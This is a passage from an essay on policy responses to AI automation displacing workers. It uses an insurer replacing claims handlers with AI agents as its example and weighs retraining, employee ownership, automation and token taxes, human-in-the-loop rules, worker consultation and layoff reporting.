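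Retraining treats displaced people as capable of doing other work. The programmes with the best evidence screen applicants and train them for industries with unfilled jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which several of these programmes raised earnings by well over 10%. The programmes were small and chose people likely to succeed, so results could be worse for a whole office of claims handlers. Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the agenda for its research funding, suggests a "fire drill" in which one state quickly expands selected programmes to see whether they still work. A successful drill would not show that the new jobs will last.

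Ownership gives workers a share of the gains even if their wages fall. Brookings, the American research institute, lists public wealth funds and broad share ownership among the ideas under debate in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in June President Trump told reporters he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. A small holding in a national fund pays a dividend but gives the handlers no influence over their own employer. Shares in the insurer might give them some. Kurtulus and Kruse (2017), in *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?*, found that listed American companies with employee ownership cut fewer jobs in downturns, although these companies may also differ in other ways. Workers who own shares in their employer also risk losing their savings and their job together.

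Taxes on automation could pay for the other remedies or slow displacement. Anthropic lists them, without necessarily endorsing them, as a way to offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers. There is a case for at least ending the tax advantage that machines already have. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. At those rates, a worker who costs $50,000 before tax costs the insurer $62,500, while an agent that costs $55,000 before tax costs $57,750, so the insurer would choose the agent even though the person is cheaper for society.

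A tax that went further would also discourage useful automation. Brookings mentions proposals to tax tokens. Tokens are simple to measure, but the tax would apply equally to agents that replace handlers and agents that help them. It would also make automated monitors more expensive, so firms might check their agents less to save money.

Lawmakers could instead protect jobs by requiring a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, and note that professions tend to present it as a way of catching errors. They want its supporters to admit when the aim is to save jobs, so that people can debate the drawbacks. Patients, for example, might suffer if a rule kept a doctor in a process that worked better without one. But a society could openly decide that some jobs are worth paying more to keep, much as it subsidises farms or theatres.

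Unlike these measures, consultation would give the handlers a say before the insurer decides, and it costs much less than a basic income. US federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but a layoff of fewer than 50 people at a site generally does not count, so the 40 handlers might get no warning. EU law would require the insurer to consult the handlers' representatives first and try to reach an agreement with them. The representatives could propose the three-day week or ask for part of the savings. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) found that wages hardly changed at German companies required to have workers on their boards, and that these companies invested more, if anything, though employers may fear that giving workers influence will drive away investment.

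Consultation works only if people know what is happening. BIEN cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which American employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026 and attributed 38,579 of them to AI. Such figures depend on what employers choose to disclose, and they leave out jobs that are never advertised. Amodei has asked for better data on displacement. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the government, along with positions left unfilled because of AI. These reports could matter most to people the insurer would have hired next year, because employers have no duty to consult people they never hired.
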